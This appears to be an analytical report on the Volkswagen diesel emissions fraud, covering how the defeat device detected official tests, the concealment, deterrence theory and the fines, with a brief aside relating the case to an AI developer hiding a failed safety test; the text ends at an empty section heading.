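# The Volkswagen emissions fraud as a test of whether imprisoning executives deters

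## How Volkswagen cheated emissions tests and was caught

Between 2009 and 2015, Volkswagen, the German carmaker that also owns Audi and Porsche, sold about 585,000 diesel cars in the United States with software that let them pass official exhaust tests, although their emissions on the road were too high to pass. As many as 11 million vehicles worldwide may have carried similar software, according to DW's *Volkswagen admits guilt in US criminal charges*. The company admitted the deception to American regulators in September 2015. It later paid more than 30 billion euros, and American judges sent two of its employees to prison. Because the case led to both corporate payments and prison sentences, it is a test of whether punishing individuals changes an industry's conduct more than fining firms does, and whether the answer would apply to an AI developer that hid a failed safety test.

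### Nitrogen oxides and the laboratory test

Nitrogen oxides, or NOx, are the gases nitric oxide and nitrogen dioxide, which form in the heat of an engine. They irritate the lungs and contribute to ground-level ozone, so governments limit how much a car may emit.

To sell a new model in the United States, a carmaker needs a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). It must apply for each model year and submit test results. California's regulator, the California Air Resources Board (CARB), issues its own approval under rules at least as strict. The car is tested on a chassis dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the wheels turn while the car stays in place. A driver follows a fixed pattern of speeds while instruments measure the exhaust. The main American test, FTP-75, imitates town driving. It lasts 1,877 seconds and covers 11.04 miles at an average of 21.2 miles per hour.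 The cars at issue had to emit less than 0.07 grams of NOx per mile, or about 0.043 grams per kilometre.

The pattern of speeds in the emissions test is public. *How They Did It*, a technical analysis of the Volkswagen software by Contag, Li and colleagues, points out that publication keeps the test fair and repeatable but also lets manufacturers know exactly what a car under test will do. American rules also did not require anyone to check passenger cars on the road.

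The law anticipated cheating but relied on manufacturers to describe their own software honestly. An applicant had to list and justify every design element that adjusted the emission controls in response to speed, temperature or any other reading. An element that weakened the controls in ordinary driving without an accepted reason, such as protecting the engine from damage, was a defeat device, and the EPA would refuse the certificate.

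Cheating was tempting for diesel engineers because several ways of reducing NOx increase soot. A diesel engine produces both pollutants because it injects fuel into hot compressed air, where the fuel mixes unevenly. Feeding some exhaust gas back into the engine cuts NOx sharply but produces more soot. A filter catches the soot and gradually clogs, so roughly every 500 kilometres the engine has to run hot for 10 to 15 minutes to burn it clean. Contag and colleagues cite a complaint by the State of New York, which alleged that Volkswagen's filter would have lasted only 50,000 miles under normal load, instead of the required 120,000.

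Other equipment treats the NOx after it leaves the cylinders. A lean NOx trap stores the gas for up to five minutes and then needs a few seconds of extra fuel to empty the trap, which reduces mileage and makes more soot. Selective catalytic reduction sprays a urea solution into the exhaust. It works better than the trap, but the car must carry a tank of the fluid that someone has to refill.

### How the software recognised a test

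In 2006 Volkswagen engineers were designing a two-litre diesel engine for the US, where a much stricter NOx limit would apply in full from the 2007 model year. Their supervisors concluded that they could not meet the limit and also attract enough buyers. Volkswagen admitted this in the US Department of Justice's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement* of January 2017, the fullest official account of the affair, but did not say that a clean diesel was impossible. For the larger three-litre engine, which Audi developed, the motive was plainly commercial, because using less urea allowed a smaller tank, a bigger boot and longer intervals between services.

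The idea for the software also came from Audi. In May 2006 a Volkswagen engineer warned colleagues by email that Audi's function was "pure" cycle-beating, the trade's term for tuning a car to the test, and that they could not use it in that form, but they did. IAV, a Berlin company half owned by Volkswagen, admitted in its *Plea Agreement* with the US Department of Justice that its engineers helped to design the American version. When junior Volkswagen engineers objected that autumn, the matter went to the VW brand's head of engine development, named only as Supervisor B in the agreement. He ordered the work to continue and told those present, in substance, not to get caught.

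Contag and colleagues reconstructed the defeat device from technical documents that circulate among car-tuning enthusiasts and from the code in the engine control unit, the computer that runs the engine. Bosch made the unit, and the researchers found strong evidence that Bosch also wrote the code, which Volkswagen then switched on. They examined 926 versions of the code and found that 406 contained a potential defeat device, innocuously labelled the "acoustic condition".

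The software initially treated a drive as a test if conditions at engine start were within set ranges. The unit checked the coolant, fuel and oil temperatures and the air pressure. The permitted ranges were so wide (−50 to 140 °C for each temperature) that nearly any start would qualify, and the car began in its clean mode. The software then ruled out a test if too much time passed after the driver first pressed the accelerator past a set point, or if the engine turned too many times.

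From about May 2007 the code contained a more precise check. It recorded the time *t* since the car first passed a set speed and the distance *d* covered, and compared them with stored upper and lower curves:

$$d_{\text{lower}}(t) \le d \le d_{\text{upper}}(t)$$

Each pair of curves set upper and lower limits on the distance a car would have covered at each moment of a particular official test. Later versions held seven pairs, one of which closely fitted FTP-75. Once a car strayed outside a pair, the software ruled out that test for the rest of the drive. When it had ruled out all seven, it ended the clean mode. Running the clean mode on an ordinary drive did not threaten the scheme, but ending it during a test would have exposed the cheating.

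Contag and colleagues found that the result of the check fed into the settings for fuel injection and exhaust gas recirculation, which each had one set of values for the test and another for the road. On the three-litre cars, the software cut the urea dose. In road mode, the cars sometimes emitted 35 times the permitted NOx.

Around 2012, parts began to fail in customers' cars. Volkswagen's engineers suspected that the cars were staying in the clean test mode on the road and straining the exhaust system. In July 2012 the engineers explained this to two supervisors, who told them to destroy the document they had used to illustrate it. The engineers then reversed the software's logic so that cars would start in road mode and switch to the clean mode only when the software detected a test. To detect tests more accurately, they also made the software check the angle of the steering wheel, which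 nobody turns on a dynamometer. Some employees objected again, but Supervisor A, who ran engine development for the whole company, approved the feature in April 2013.

### The road study

Researchers who were not looking for fraud exposed the cars. European researchers had found that diesels exceeded their NOx limits on the road by four to seven times on average. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, wanted to know how American models compared, so it hired West Virginia University. Thiruvengadam (2019), one of the researchers on the project, recalled that the award was about $69,000.

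Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014) reported the results in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*. The team rented two diesel cars, obtained a third from a private owner, and fitted each with a portable analyser that sampled the exhaust as the car moved. The report lists them as Vehicles A, B and C. Thiruvengadam later identified them as a Volkswagen Jetta with a NOx trap, and a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5, both with urea treatment. The team drove set routes in and around Los Angeles, San Diego and San Francisco, and took the Passat to Seattle and back, nearly 4,000 kilometres. CARB's laboratory tested both Volkswagens on its rollers.

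The table gives average NOx in grams per kilometre, with the approximate multiple of the 0.043 limit in brackets.

| Route | Jetta | Passat | BMW X5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles, highway | 0.614 (14) | 0.344 (8) | 0.048 (1.1) |
| Los Angeles, city | 0.989 (23) | 0.809 (19) | 0.070 (1.6) |
| Mount Baldy, mountain road | 1.505 (35) | 0.671 (16) | 0.409 (10) |
| San Diego, city | 1.480 (34) | 0.675 (16) | no data |
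| San Francisco, city | no data | 0.815 (19) | 0.053 (1.2) |
| Laboratory, FTP-75 | 0.022 (0.5) | 0.016 (0.4) | no data |

Thompson and colleagues found that the Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the Passat 5 to 20 times. The plea agreement and the EPA give a maximum of about 40 times the limit. The Jetta reached roughly that level on one San Diego run, while its soot filter was cleaning itself.

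Some gap between road and laboratory emissions is normal. Daniel Carder, one of the study's leaders, said in WVU Today's *WVU emissions researchers help address automotive industry and regulatory challenges* (2017) that a difference of three or four times would not have surprised the team. The Volkswagens far exceeded that on most routes, while the BMW stayed close to the limit on every route except the mountain one. The BMW's results show that urea treatment could work on the road, but they do not prove that Volkswagen could have built a clean Jetta for the same price, because the BMW was a larger vehicle with a larger engine.

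The report did not accuse anyone. It suggested that the Passat's catalyst might be too small, or that Volkswagen might be saving urea, and it took the good laboratory results as confirmation that both Volkswagens were "operating as intended". It also warned against generalising from three vehicles.

### Sixteen months of concealment

Thompson and colleagues dated their report 15 May 2014. The EPA issued its notice of violation sixteen months later, on 18 September 2015. For nearly all of that time, Volkswagen knew why its diesel cars emitted more on the road than in laboratory tests, while regulators were still trying to find out.

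Some employees had learned of the findings in March 2014, and engineers formed a task force to prepare replies. According to the agreement with the US Department of Justice, three supervisors (A, D and E) decided to hide the defeat device while appearing to cooperate. On 28 April the task force briefed Supervisor E on what it could cost Volkswagen if the device were discovered, including a substantial fine for each vehicle. The concealment continued even though at least one senior manager knew the company could face a heavy penalty, and the size of that penalty may have been a reason to continue it.

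CARB ran further tests and asked increasingly specific questions. On 1 October 2014, Volkswagen employees told CARB staff that driving patterns and technical issues explained the gap. The company kept offering software and hardware fixes into the first half of 2015, none of which addressed the real cause. One software update, installed in customers' cars during maintenance from around 2014, was presented to regulators and owners as an improvement. It also added the steering-wheel check, which made the defeat device more effective.

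In January 2015 CARB refused to approve the 2016 three-litre models until Audi confirmed that they did not share the problem. Audi employees falsely assured CARB of this on 24 March, and CARB approved the cars the next day.

Volkswagen finally acted when regulators threatened its sales by warning that they might not certify its 2016 diesels. In response, employees briefed a group of supervisors on 27 July 2015. How far up the company the knowledge went at that point is in dispute. BBC's *VW papers shed light on emissions scandal* reported an allegation, based on cooperating witnesses, that executive management heard about the issue that month and authorised further concealment. Volkswagen's agreed statement records the July briefing, but it uses "supervisors" to mean people below the management board.

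On 18 August supervisors approved a script for the next day's meeting with CARB that concealed the defeat device. An employee departed from the script at the meeting and told the regulators that some cars treated their exhaust differently during tests on rollers than on the road. Volkswagen formally admitted the existence of the device on 3 September. Even then, Supervisor D gave the impression that he had only just learned of it.

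The notice of 18 September covered about 482,000 four-cylinder cars, according to Automotive Fleet's *VW, Audi Diesels Circumvented Clean-Air Regs* (2015). The later total of 585,000 includes the three-litre models. The EPA issued a second notice for those models on 2 November, and Volkswagen publicly denied that they contained any forbidden software. Seventeen days later, Audi admitted that they contained a defeat device.

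Meanwhile, employees had been destroying evidence. In late August 2015, Volkswagen's American lawyers prepared a legal hold, an order to preserve documents. Before it took effect in Germany, an in-house lawyer there told engineers that the hold was coming and they should check their files. Several took this as advice to delete them. About 40 Volkswagen and Audi employees deleted thousands of documents, and at least two asked their contacts at IAV to do the same. Supervisor A obtained a hard drive holding supervisors' emails and later asked an assistant to throw it away. Investigators working for Volkswagen recovered many of the files.

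### Cheating and covering up

Volkswagen committed two wrongs. The first, which began in 2006, was designing the defeat device and selling cars that contained it. The second, which began in the spring of 2014, was lying about the device after regulators asked why the cars polluted, and it came to include the deletions. Both involved deceit, since every application for a certificate hid the software. But a threat of punishment might work quite differently on the people involved in each. An engineer in 2006 was weighing a remote chance that somebody would one day test the car on a road. A manager in October 2014 could still tell the truth, but he was facing officials who already had the measurements, and he could not undo the sale of hundreds of thousands of cars.

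The supervisors who chose concealment in 2014 (A, D and E) were largely different people from those who approved the original design (B, C and F), who had all left those posts by the end of 2012. Supervisor D took up his post only in October 2013. Supervisors A and E had known about the software since the engineers' briefing in July 2012, and A had also approved its refinement, so he took part in both the cheating and the concealment.

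Volkswagen pleaded guilty to three offences, according to the US Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Pleads Guilty*: conspiracy, obstruction of justice, and importing cars by means of false statements. The conspiracy count covered both the cheating software and the lies to regulators, while the obstruction count covered only the destruction of documents.

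## Why punishing people might deter more than fining firms

Lawyers and economists were arguing about whom to punish for a company's offences long before the Volkswagen affair. A company usually has far more money than its employees and collects most of the profit from the offence. But individuals decide to break the law, and a fine on their employer may barely affect them. Some therefore favour prison for managers, while others argue that a well-designed fine on the firm can make managers obey the law without it.

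### Certainty, severity and speed

General deterrence is the effect of punishing one offender on the conduct of others who learn of the punishment. Specific deterrence is the effect on the offender's own later conduct. The claim about Volkswagen concerns general deterrence because it is about managers at other carmakers.

Since the eighteenth-century Italian philosopher Cesare Beccaria, theorists have distinguished how likely a punishment is, how severe it is, and how soon it follows the offence. The American criminologist Nagin concludes in *Deterrence*, a review of the research, that the likelihood of getting caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment. *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a summary from the US Department of Justice's research institute, the NIJ, adds that short prison terms may deter but that lengthening already long ones achieves little. Researchers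 have studied speed much less, partly because its effect is unclear even in theory. Someone who owes a fine gains by paying later, whereas someone facing prison may want to get it over with.

Most of this evidence comes from ordinary crime and may not apply to corporate crime. Braithwaite (1981), in *The Limits of Economism in Controlling Harmful Corporate Conduct*, argued that deterrence has considerable force against corporate crime even though it had largely failed against common crime. One possible reason is that managers, such as senior engineers, have more to lose. Nagin points out that people can lose their friends, standing and livelihood because of an arrest, whatever sentence a court later passes.

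### The expected penalty

The economist Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, treated offending as a choice like any other. People offend, he assumed, when they expect to get more from it than from spending the same time and resources on something else. He wrote the expected value of an offence as

$$EU = p\,U(Y - f) + (1 - p)\,U(Y)$$

where *p* is the probability of conviction, *Y* is the gain from the offence, *f* is the punishment expressed as a sum of money, and *U* is the value the person places on each outcome. For someone who values every euro equally, this reduces to *Y* − *pf*. If *Y* counts only what the offence brings beyond the honest alternative, the threat deters when

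$$p \times f > Y$$

The left-hand side is the expected penalty. For this person, doubling the probability of punishment has the same effect as doubling its severity. A smaller expected penalty than the formula gives is enough to deter a cautious person, but someone who enjoys risk needs a larger one.

In a hypothetical case, cheating on an emissions test would earn a carmaker an extra €500 million and the manager in charge of the engine a €200,000 bonus. The manager would be willing to pay €3 million to avoid a prison term and the end of his career.

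| Who decides | Gain from cheating | Chance of punishment | Penalty | Expected penalty | Deterred? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm, moderate fine | €500 million | 10% | €3 billion | €300 million | No |
| Firm, heavy fine | €500 million | 10% | €6 billion | €600 million | Yes |
| Manager, for a bonus | €200,000 | 10% | €3 million | €300,000 | Yes |
| Manager, to keep his job | €500,000 | 10% | €3 million | €300,000 | No |
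| Manager, for a bonus, hard to convict | €200,000 | 2.5% | €3 million | €75,000 | No |

To deter the firm, the fine has to exceed €5 billion. The manager's bonus is so much smaller than the firm's gain that the threat of prison outweighs it at the same odds of punishment. If the law punishes only the firm, and the firm neither dismisses him nor takes back the bonus, his expected penalty is zero however large the fine.

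The threat of prison does not always deter, though. In the fourth row, the manager believes that refusing to cheat would give him an even chance of losing a job worth €1 million to him. Cheating therefore saves him €500,000 on average, and the threat of prison is no longer enough to stop him. In the last row, prosecutors who catch the firm convict this manager only one time in four. A firm's guilt can be obvious even when nobody can prove who gave the order, so an individual's chance of punishment is often lower than the firm's.

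### Where fines on firms fall short

A fine cannot take more than the firm has. The American law professor Coffee (1981), in *No Soul to Damn*, called this limit the deterrence trap. He imagined a company worth $10 million that could gain $1 million from a crime. If its chance of getting caught is 8 per cent, the fine has to exceed $12.5 million to deter it. The company cannot pay that much, so threatening it with $50 million adds nothing. Coffee thought low odds of detection were typical of corporate crime, because many victims never learn that anyone has harmed them. People who breathe slightly more nitrogen oxide than the law allows are a good example.

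Volkswagen was rich enough to pay more than €30 billion and survive, but even a penalty that large may not deter fraud if punishment is unlikely. A threat of €30 billion outweighs a gain of up to €3 billion if the chance of punishment is 10 per cent, but only €300 million if the chance is 1 per cent. No road tests were required in 2006, so an engineer could easily have put the chance that low. Only the penalty that people expect can deter them, and no one at the time had reason to expect one so large.

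Courts may also hesitate to impose a fine as large as the formula requires. Coffee argued that judges hold back because they see the cost pass from shareholders to lenders, then to workers who lose their jobs and customers who pay higher prices. In the major American price-fixing case over electrical equipment in the 1950s, companies paid an average of $16,550. General Electric paid the most, $437,500, which was 0.1 per cent of its profit.

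A fine that hurts the company may not hurt the manager who exposed it to the risk. Shareholders bear the fine, but the manager keeps the promotion or bonus unless someone takes it away. Coffee described a middle manager who has a 50 per cent chance of dismissal if he misses his profit target by obeying the law. He might accept a 40 per cent chance that the company will be caught breaking the law, even if the company would find that risk appalling.

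Coffee's examples included engineers at Ford who had tampered with cars undergoing federal emissions tests. Ford paid $7 million in penalties. He doubted that Ford's senior management would have approved the tampering even tacitly, partly because he thought nobody could rig such tests for long without detection. Volkswagen's engineers rigged emissions tests undetected for years, on orders from the VW brand's head of engine development.

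The firm's interests and the manager's diverge further over time. In *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, an analysis of how the law should hold companies liable, Arlen and Kraakman (1997) note that a manager may have retired or joined another firm by the time anyone discovers the offence. The supervisors who approved Volkswagen's original software had all left those posts before the company confessed. Prosecutors could still charge them, even though fining the company in 2017 could not affect them through their old jobs.

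Prison avoids several of these problems. Coffee gave two reasons why the deterrence trap does not protect individuals: a manager usually gains much less from the crime than the firm does, and a court can imprison someone who has no money left. Prison also limits how far an employer can shield a manager from punishment. Companies often reimburse their managers' legal costs and sometimes their fines, and they can pay higher salaries in advance to people in risky posts. They can also pay extra for the risk of prison, but the manager must still serve any sentence.

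Coffee accepted that the pressures of the job can offset the threat of prison. In his example, a manager regards a conviction as three times as bad as dismissal. If breaking the law carries a 25 per cent chance of conviction and refusing carries a 75 per cent chance of dismissal, the two threats cancel out.

He also cited experiments in which businessmen took bigger risks in small groups than they did alone, possibly because groups grow more optimistic about overcoming difficulties. That weakens the case for both fines and prison, because a team that is sure nobody will ever test its car on the road won't expect to face either.

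### When fining the firm is enough

The economic case for punishing only the firm starts from the firm's power over its staff. A company that must pay for the harm its employees cause has a strong reason to prevent it, and it can watch them more closely than the state can. It can also dismiss someone on suspicion, without a trial.

Polinsky and Shavell (1993), in *Should Employees Be Subject to Fines and Imprisonment*, worked out when making the firm pay is enough to deter its employees. In their model, a firm pays for any accident its employees cause and sets wages to encourage care. After an accident, it can withhold the employee's wages and recover whatever else the employee owns. If employees stand to lose enough relative to the harm, they take the right amount of care and the state has no need to punish them. Otherwise they take too little care, even if the firm always pays.

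Their main example involves an accident that does $500,000 of damage. It has a 4 per cent chance of happening if the employee is careless and a 1 per cent chance if he is careful. Care costs him $2,000 in effort and saves $15,000 in expected damage, so he ought to take it. The firm must offer him $30,000 a year after the cost of care, and the worst it can do to him is withhold his pay. To leave a careful worker with $30,000, it must promise $32,323 for a year without an accident:

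$$0.99 \times 32{,}323 - 2{,}000 \approx 30{,}000$$

But a careless worker on the same contract expects more:

$$0.96 \times 32{,}323 \approx 31{,}030$$

So he is careless, and the firm can do nothing about it. Polinsky and Shavell then let the state impose a $100,000 fine that the firm could not have collected itself. The accident-free wage rises to $33,333 to cover the risk. A careful worker still expects $30,000, but a careless one now expects only $28,000:

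$$0.96 \times 33{,}333 - 0.04 \times 100{,}000 \approx 28{,}000$$

The employee takes care. The firm benefits too, even though it pays a higher wage, because its expected costs fall from $50,000 per worker to $38,000, or to $37,000 if the law deducts the employee's fine from what the firm owes.

Polinsky and Shavell thought that few employees, even chief executives, could pay for the harm a large company can do. They therefore proposed penalizing employees personally, with prison where employees can't pay a large enough fine and the social cost of imprisonment is low enough. They saw no benefit in charging the firm more than the harm unless it sometimes escapes liability. In that case, the payment should equal the harm divided by the probability of liability, so a harm of €1 billion with a one-in-ten chance of liability calls for a payment of €10 billion. A payment that large can exceed what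 the firm is able to pay, which is the trap Coffee described.

In the model, employees are careless and the firm wants them to be careful, which only partly fits Volkswagen. Junior engineers there objected twice, and heads of engine development overruled them. The threat of a fine against the company could have prevented the fraud only if someone above those supervisors would have stopped them to protect the company. Coffee argued similarly that as long as crime is profitable on average, a company may regard a convicted employee as merely unlucky and see no reason to watch the others more closely.

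A fine on the firm can also discourage it from looking for wrongdoing. Arlen and Kraakman imagined a company that does no monitoring. Five employees break the law and the authorities detect each offence with a probability of one in five, so the company expects to pay one fine, *F*. If it monitors its staff, only three offend, but the chance of detection rises to one in two because the company's own records help investigators. It now expects to pay

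$$3 \times \tfrac{1}{2} \times F = 1.5F$$

plus the cost of monitoring. It is therefore better off not knowing, and raising the fine makes this worse. Hamdani and Klement, writing about professional firms such as accountants, similarly argue that penalties harsh enough to destroy a firm may discourage it from monitoring.

Arlen and Kraakman propose a high penalty, with a large discount for firms that monitor their staff, investigate suspicions and report what they find. Even a firm that does all this would pay the harm divided by the probability of detection, so it would have no reason to seek profit from offences. The discount is meant to give the company a reason to help investigators. The threat of a huge fine alone does not do this, and it did not make Volkswagen's staff confess in 2014.

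The same problem can arise with people. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a manager has already cheated and faces a punishment equivalent to €3 million if he confesses. If he conceals the offence, he has a 60 per cent chance of being caught and receiving a punishment equivalent to €4 million. His expected punishment is then €2.4 million, so he will keep quiet. A heavier punishment for the original offence would give him more reason to conceal it, unless the law also offered a lighter sentence for confessing. A threat of prison might therefore have discouraged the cheating in 2006 but encouraged the lying in 2014. Bargaining with prosecutors can offset this because, as Coffee observed, defendants have a reason to implicate one another to get a lighter sentence.

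The remaining objection is that prosecutors may imprison the wrong people. Coffee (1980), in *Corporate Crime and Punishment*, had urged a focus on the individual decision-maker, but his 1981 article warned against pursuing individuals alone and concluded that the law must punish both the firm and the individual. Large firms can easily replace middle managers, so senior executives can make them scapegoats, profess shock at what they did, and go on demanding the results that led to the crime. It can also be hard to tell who made a decision. In a later getAbstract interview, *The Prosecutor’s Role Has Been Minimized*, Coffee attributed the lack of prison sentences after the 2008 financial crisis partly to the way huge institutions spread decisions across a bureaucracy.

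The case for using both fines and personal sanctions is more persuasive than the case for either alone. Fines give a company a reason to control its staff, and personal sanctions reach people whom the company cannot or will not control. But the theory cannot show which mattered more in the car industry, because that depends on how likely managers thought punishment was and on who went to prison.

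### The argument in five premises

This report tests the argument that imprisoning people changed the car industry's conduct more than the fines did. The argument rests on five premises, each of which evidence could refute.

1. **Fines left the decision-makers largely untouched.** This would be false if Volkswagen recovered a large share of the responsible managers' wealth, cancelled their bonuses, or dismissed them because of what the company had to pay. Losses on their own Volkswagen shares would count too. The amounts matter only in relation to what each person had gained and still owned, since a payment that sounds enormous to the public might be a small part of an executive's fortune. Insurance or reimbursement would support the premise, because the money would then have come from somebody else.

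2. **Prison reached the people who decided.** The plea agreement shows that supervisors ordered the software and chose to conceal it. If the prisoners were mainly subordinates who carried out those orders, while the supervisors and anyone above them stayed free, the premise fails. A weaker version might survive, because an engineer who sees another engineer go to prison may refuse to write such software. Executives could draw the opposite lesson, that somebody junior will take the blame.

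3. **Managers at other firms noticed and saw more risk to themselves.** Deterrence works through what people believe about their own chances. Surveys, interviews or internal documents could show that managers knew little about the sentences, or thought them irrelevant to anyone outside Volkswagen. The premise would also fail if managers had come to fear discovery as soon as the scandal broke in September 2015, and the later prison sentences added nothing to that fear. Evidence that they feared only for their company's money would likewise count against it.

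4. **Conduct improved afterwards.** Measurements of cars on the road could refute this by showing that new models still emitted far more NOx than in the laboratory. So could the discovery of defeat devices in cars that engineers designed after the first prison sentences. The date of design matters because a new engine takes years to develop, and a car that went on sale soon after a sentence reflects earlier decisions. Lower emissions would not be enough to show that companies had become more honest with regulators. A carmaker could clean up its exhaust and still lie about other test results.

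5. **Nothing else explains the improvement better.** On-road testing is an obvious rival, since it raises the probability of detection without changing the punishment at all. Fines, lost sales, bad publicity and cheaper equipment for cleaning exhaust are others. The premise would fail if emissions fell when new tests took effect, whether or not courts had recently imprisoned anyone. It would also fail if carmakers improved just as much where managers faced no realistic threat of prison. The best evidence in its favour would be a change that followed the sentences closely, appeared mainly among managers exposed to similar prosecution, and occurred where neither the tests nor the fines had changed.

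## What Volkswagen paid and who bore the cost

The diesel fraud has cost Volkswagen about €33 billion, but only about an eighth of that was punishment in the strict sense. Most of the rest went on buying back or repairing cars, compensating people, offsetting the pollution and paying lawyers. German prosecutors also took more than €2 billion as disgorgement, which removes the profit from an offence without punishing it. A company that only has to hand back its gain when caught ends up no worse off than if it had obeyed the law, and it keeps the gain if it isn't caught.

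| Date | Payment | Amount | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2016 | Buybacks, repairs and payments for US owners | up to $10.03 billion | Compensation |
| June 2016 | Trust to reduce NOx in the US | $2.7 billion | Repair |
| June 2016 | Support for zero-emission vehicles in the US | $2 billion | Repair |
| June 2016 | Consumer claims by 44 US states, Washington, D.C. and Puerto Rico | $603 million | Mixed |
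| By 2020 | US dealers | $1.2 billion | Compensation |
| January 2017 | US criminal fine | $2.8 billion | Punishment |
| January 2017 | US civil penalties | $1.5 billion | Punishment |
| 2018 | German order against Volkswagen | €1 billion | €5 million punishment, €995 million disgorgement |
| 2018 | German order against Audi | €800 million | €5 million punishment, €795 million disgorgement |
| May 2019 | German order against Porsche | €535 million | €4 million punishment, €531 million disgorgement |

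The first three rows make up the civil settlement of up to $14.7 billion over the two-litre cars. According to the EPA's *Volkswagen to Spend Up to $14.7 Billion to Settle Allegations of Cheating* (2016), owners could sell their cars back for between $12,500 and $44,000, the retail value in September 2015, just before the scandal broke. If regulators approved a modification, owners could instead keep the car and have it fixed. They received compensation either way. Volkswagen had to buy back or fix at least 85 per cent of the cars or pay more into the NOx trust. The $2 billion for zero-emission vehicles, spread over ten years, was partly an investment, since better infrastructure could help Volkswagen sell electric cars too.

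The ABA Journal's *Volkswagen to pay $15.3B to resolve emissions-cheating claims* reported the $603 million for the states, and Fortune (2020) reported the payment to dealers. The American items in the table add up to nearly $21 billion, so about half of Volkswagen's total bill came from roughly 5 per cent of the rigged cars.

Claims are still open in several other countries. According to Volkswagen's *Annual Report 2025*, the company settled the Dutch class actions over its main four-cylinder diesel engine in July 2025, while about 5,000 individual lawsuits remained in Germany. In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen, Audi and Porsche about €500 million for a separate offence, cooperating with other German carmakers on technical questions about urea treatment when they should have been competing.

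### Why the German fines were so small

German prosecutors fined the three companies for failing to supervise their staff, which is a regulatory offence and not a crime. Investigators in Braunschweig found breaches of monitoring duties in Volkswagen's engine development department, and Volkswagen accepted the order without appealing. The law capped each penalty at €5 million, which Volkswagen explained in the Audi case was the maximum for a negligent offence. The rest of each fine was disgorgement. Across the three orders, the penalties came to €14 million and the disgorgement to €2.32 billion.

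As a threat, this was almost worthless. If the €995 million that prosecutors took from Volkswagen was its true gain, and the €1 billion order was all it had to fear, cheating would have paid on average unless the chance of punishment exceeded

$$\frac{995}{1000} = 99.5\%$$

The order may have protected Volkswagen from heavier penalties elsewhere in Europe. In February 2026 French authorities indicted the company before a criminal court in Paris. Volkswagen argues that the German order already covered the cars sold in France, and that European law forbids punishing the same conduct twice. It says courts or authorities in several countries, including Spain, Belgium, Austria, Switzerland and Portugal, have agreed.

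### The American criminal fine

American prosecutors could seek much larger fines. The maximum was twice the gain or loss from the offence for two of Volkswagen's three felonies, the conspiracy and the false import statements, and $500,000 for the third, obstruction of justice.

Within those limits, American judges consult sentencing guidelines that recommend a range. The plea agreement with the US Department of Justice sets out the prosecutors' calculation. They estimated the victims' losses, then halved the figure to $8.54 billion because both sides risked losing at trial. Next they scored the company's blameworthiness, starting from the 5 points every company gets. Volkswagen got 5 more because it was large and senior people had taken part in the offence, condoned it or wilfully ignored it. Destroying documents added 3 points, and cooperating with the investigation took away 2. The total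 of 11 called for a fine of two to four times the halved loss figure, or between $17.1 billion and $34.2 billion.

Volkswagen paid $2.8 billion, about 16 per cent of the minimum. Prosecutors took roughly 20 per cent off the minimum for cooperation and then subtracted $11 billion for what the company had already agreed to pay car owners and the NOx trust:

$$17.1 \times 0.8 - 11 \approx 2.7$$

Volkswagen still had to pay the $11 billion for which it received credit. A firm deciding whether to cheat considers the total it would pay, however the law classifies each part. The owners' settlement alone could cost about $20,000 per car, surely far more than the software had saved on each one. The discount for cooperation, worth more than $3 billion, did reduce that total. Arlen and Kraakman's proposed discount would require a firm to report its offence voluntarily. Volkswagen had not done so, but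 its lawyers disclosed the destruction of documents and interviewed hundreds of witnesses.

The agreement also barred Volkswagen from claiming tax relief on the fine or getting reimbursed for it. The US Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Sentenced in Connection with Conspiracy to Cheat U.S. Emissions Tests* records that the federal court in Detroit accepted these terms.

### The monitor

Volkswagen also accepted three years of probation and agreed to retain an independent monitor for up to three years. The monitor had authority over both the German parent company and its American subsidiary, and had to ensure that they set up an effective compliance programme. Prosecutors could extend the arrangement by up to a year if Volkswagen failed to meet its obligations, or end it early if they no longer saw a need for it.

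By January 2017 the company had created a management board seat for legal affairs and compliance, reorganised its whistleblower system and started auditing reforms to its engine development. Prosecutors still called the clean-up incomplete. A monitor raises the chance that another offence will be discovered, but only at the company under supervision. If Volkswagen behaved better after 2017, the monitor may be part of the reason, so the best test of general deterrence is how carmakers without a monitor behaved.

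### How heavy the bill was

Volkswagen's reported figures for the cost of the fraud add up to about €33.4 billion through 2025, slightly above the €32 billion given in Bloomberg Law's *Volkswagen EVs Outsell Tesla in Europe a Decade After Dieselgate* (2025). Most of that is the €31.3 billion that its finance chief, Frank Witter, gave as the cost so far in early 2020, according to Reuters. *Key events*, a note to Volkswagen's 2020 accounts, adds €0.9 billion, and the company recorded another €0.75 billion for 2021. Its *Group Management Report* puts the parent company's charge for 2022 at €0.3 billion. The *Annual Report 2023* and *Annual Report 2024* list no material diesel charges, and Volkswagen recorded €0.1 billion for 2025. The total excludes any future payment to investors, who are claiming €8.6 billion in lawsuits that German courts have yet to decide.

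The scandal did by far the most financial damage in its first year. Volkswagen set aside €16.2 billion in its 2015 accounts, which wiped out an operating profit of €12.7 billion and produced its largest annual loss up to then, according to Fortune's *Volkswagen Confirms Its Biggest Annual Loss Ever After $18 Billion Hit* (2016). After that the business absorbed the cost fairly easily. In 2016 Volkswagen charged €6.4 billion for the scandal against an operating result of €14.6 billion. In 2018 it charged €3.2 billion and still made an operating profit of €13.9 billion and sold a record 10.8 million vehicles, according to *VW sees steady profits in 2018 results* (2019).

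In 2019 Volkswagen earned €14.0 billion after tax, and its automotive division had a net cash flow of €10.8 billion. At those rates, the scandal cost about two years and five months of profit, or three years of cash flow. The penalty was severe but well short of the deterrence trap.

Volkswagen's gain from cheating is harder to establish. The nearest thing to an official estimate is the €2.32 billion that German prosecutors took from the three companies as economic benefit. Volkswagen's own part comes to €93 for each of the 10.7 million vehicles in the order. The estimate is shaky because Volkswagen did not appeal, so no court tested its part, and because Porsche said its own levy depended largely on how profitable the company was.

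Taken at face value, though, the estimated gain of €2.32 billion is about one-fourteenth of the eventual €33.4 billion cost. Cheating would have been a bad bet for a company that expected to pay that much if caught and thought the chance of being caught was above 7 per cent. If the true gain was three times as large, the threshold rises to about 21 per cent.

### Who bore the cost

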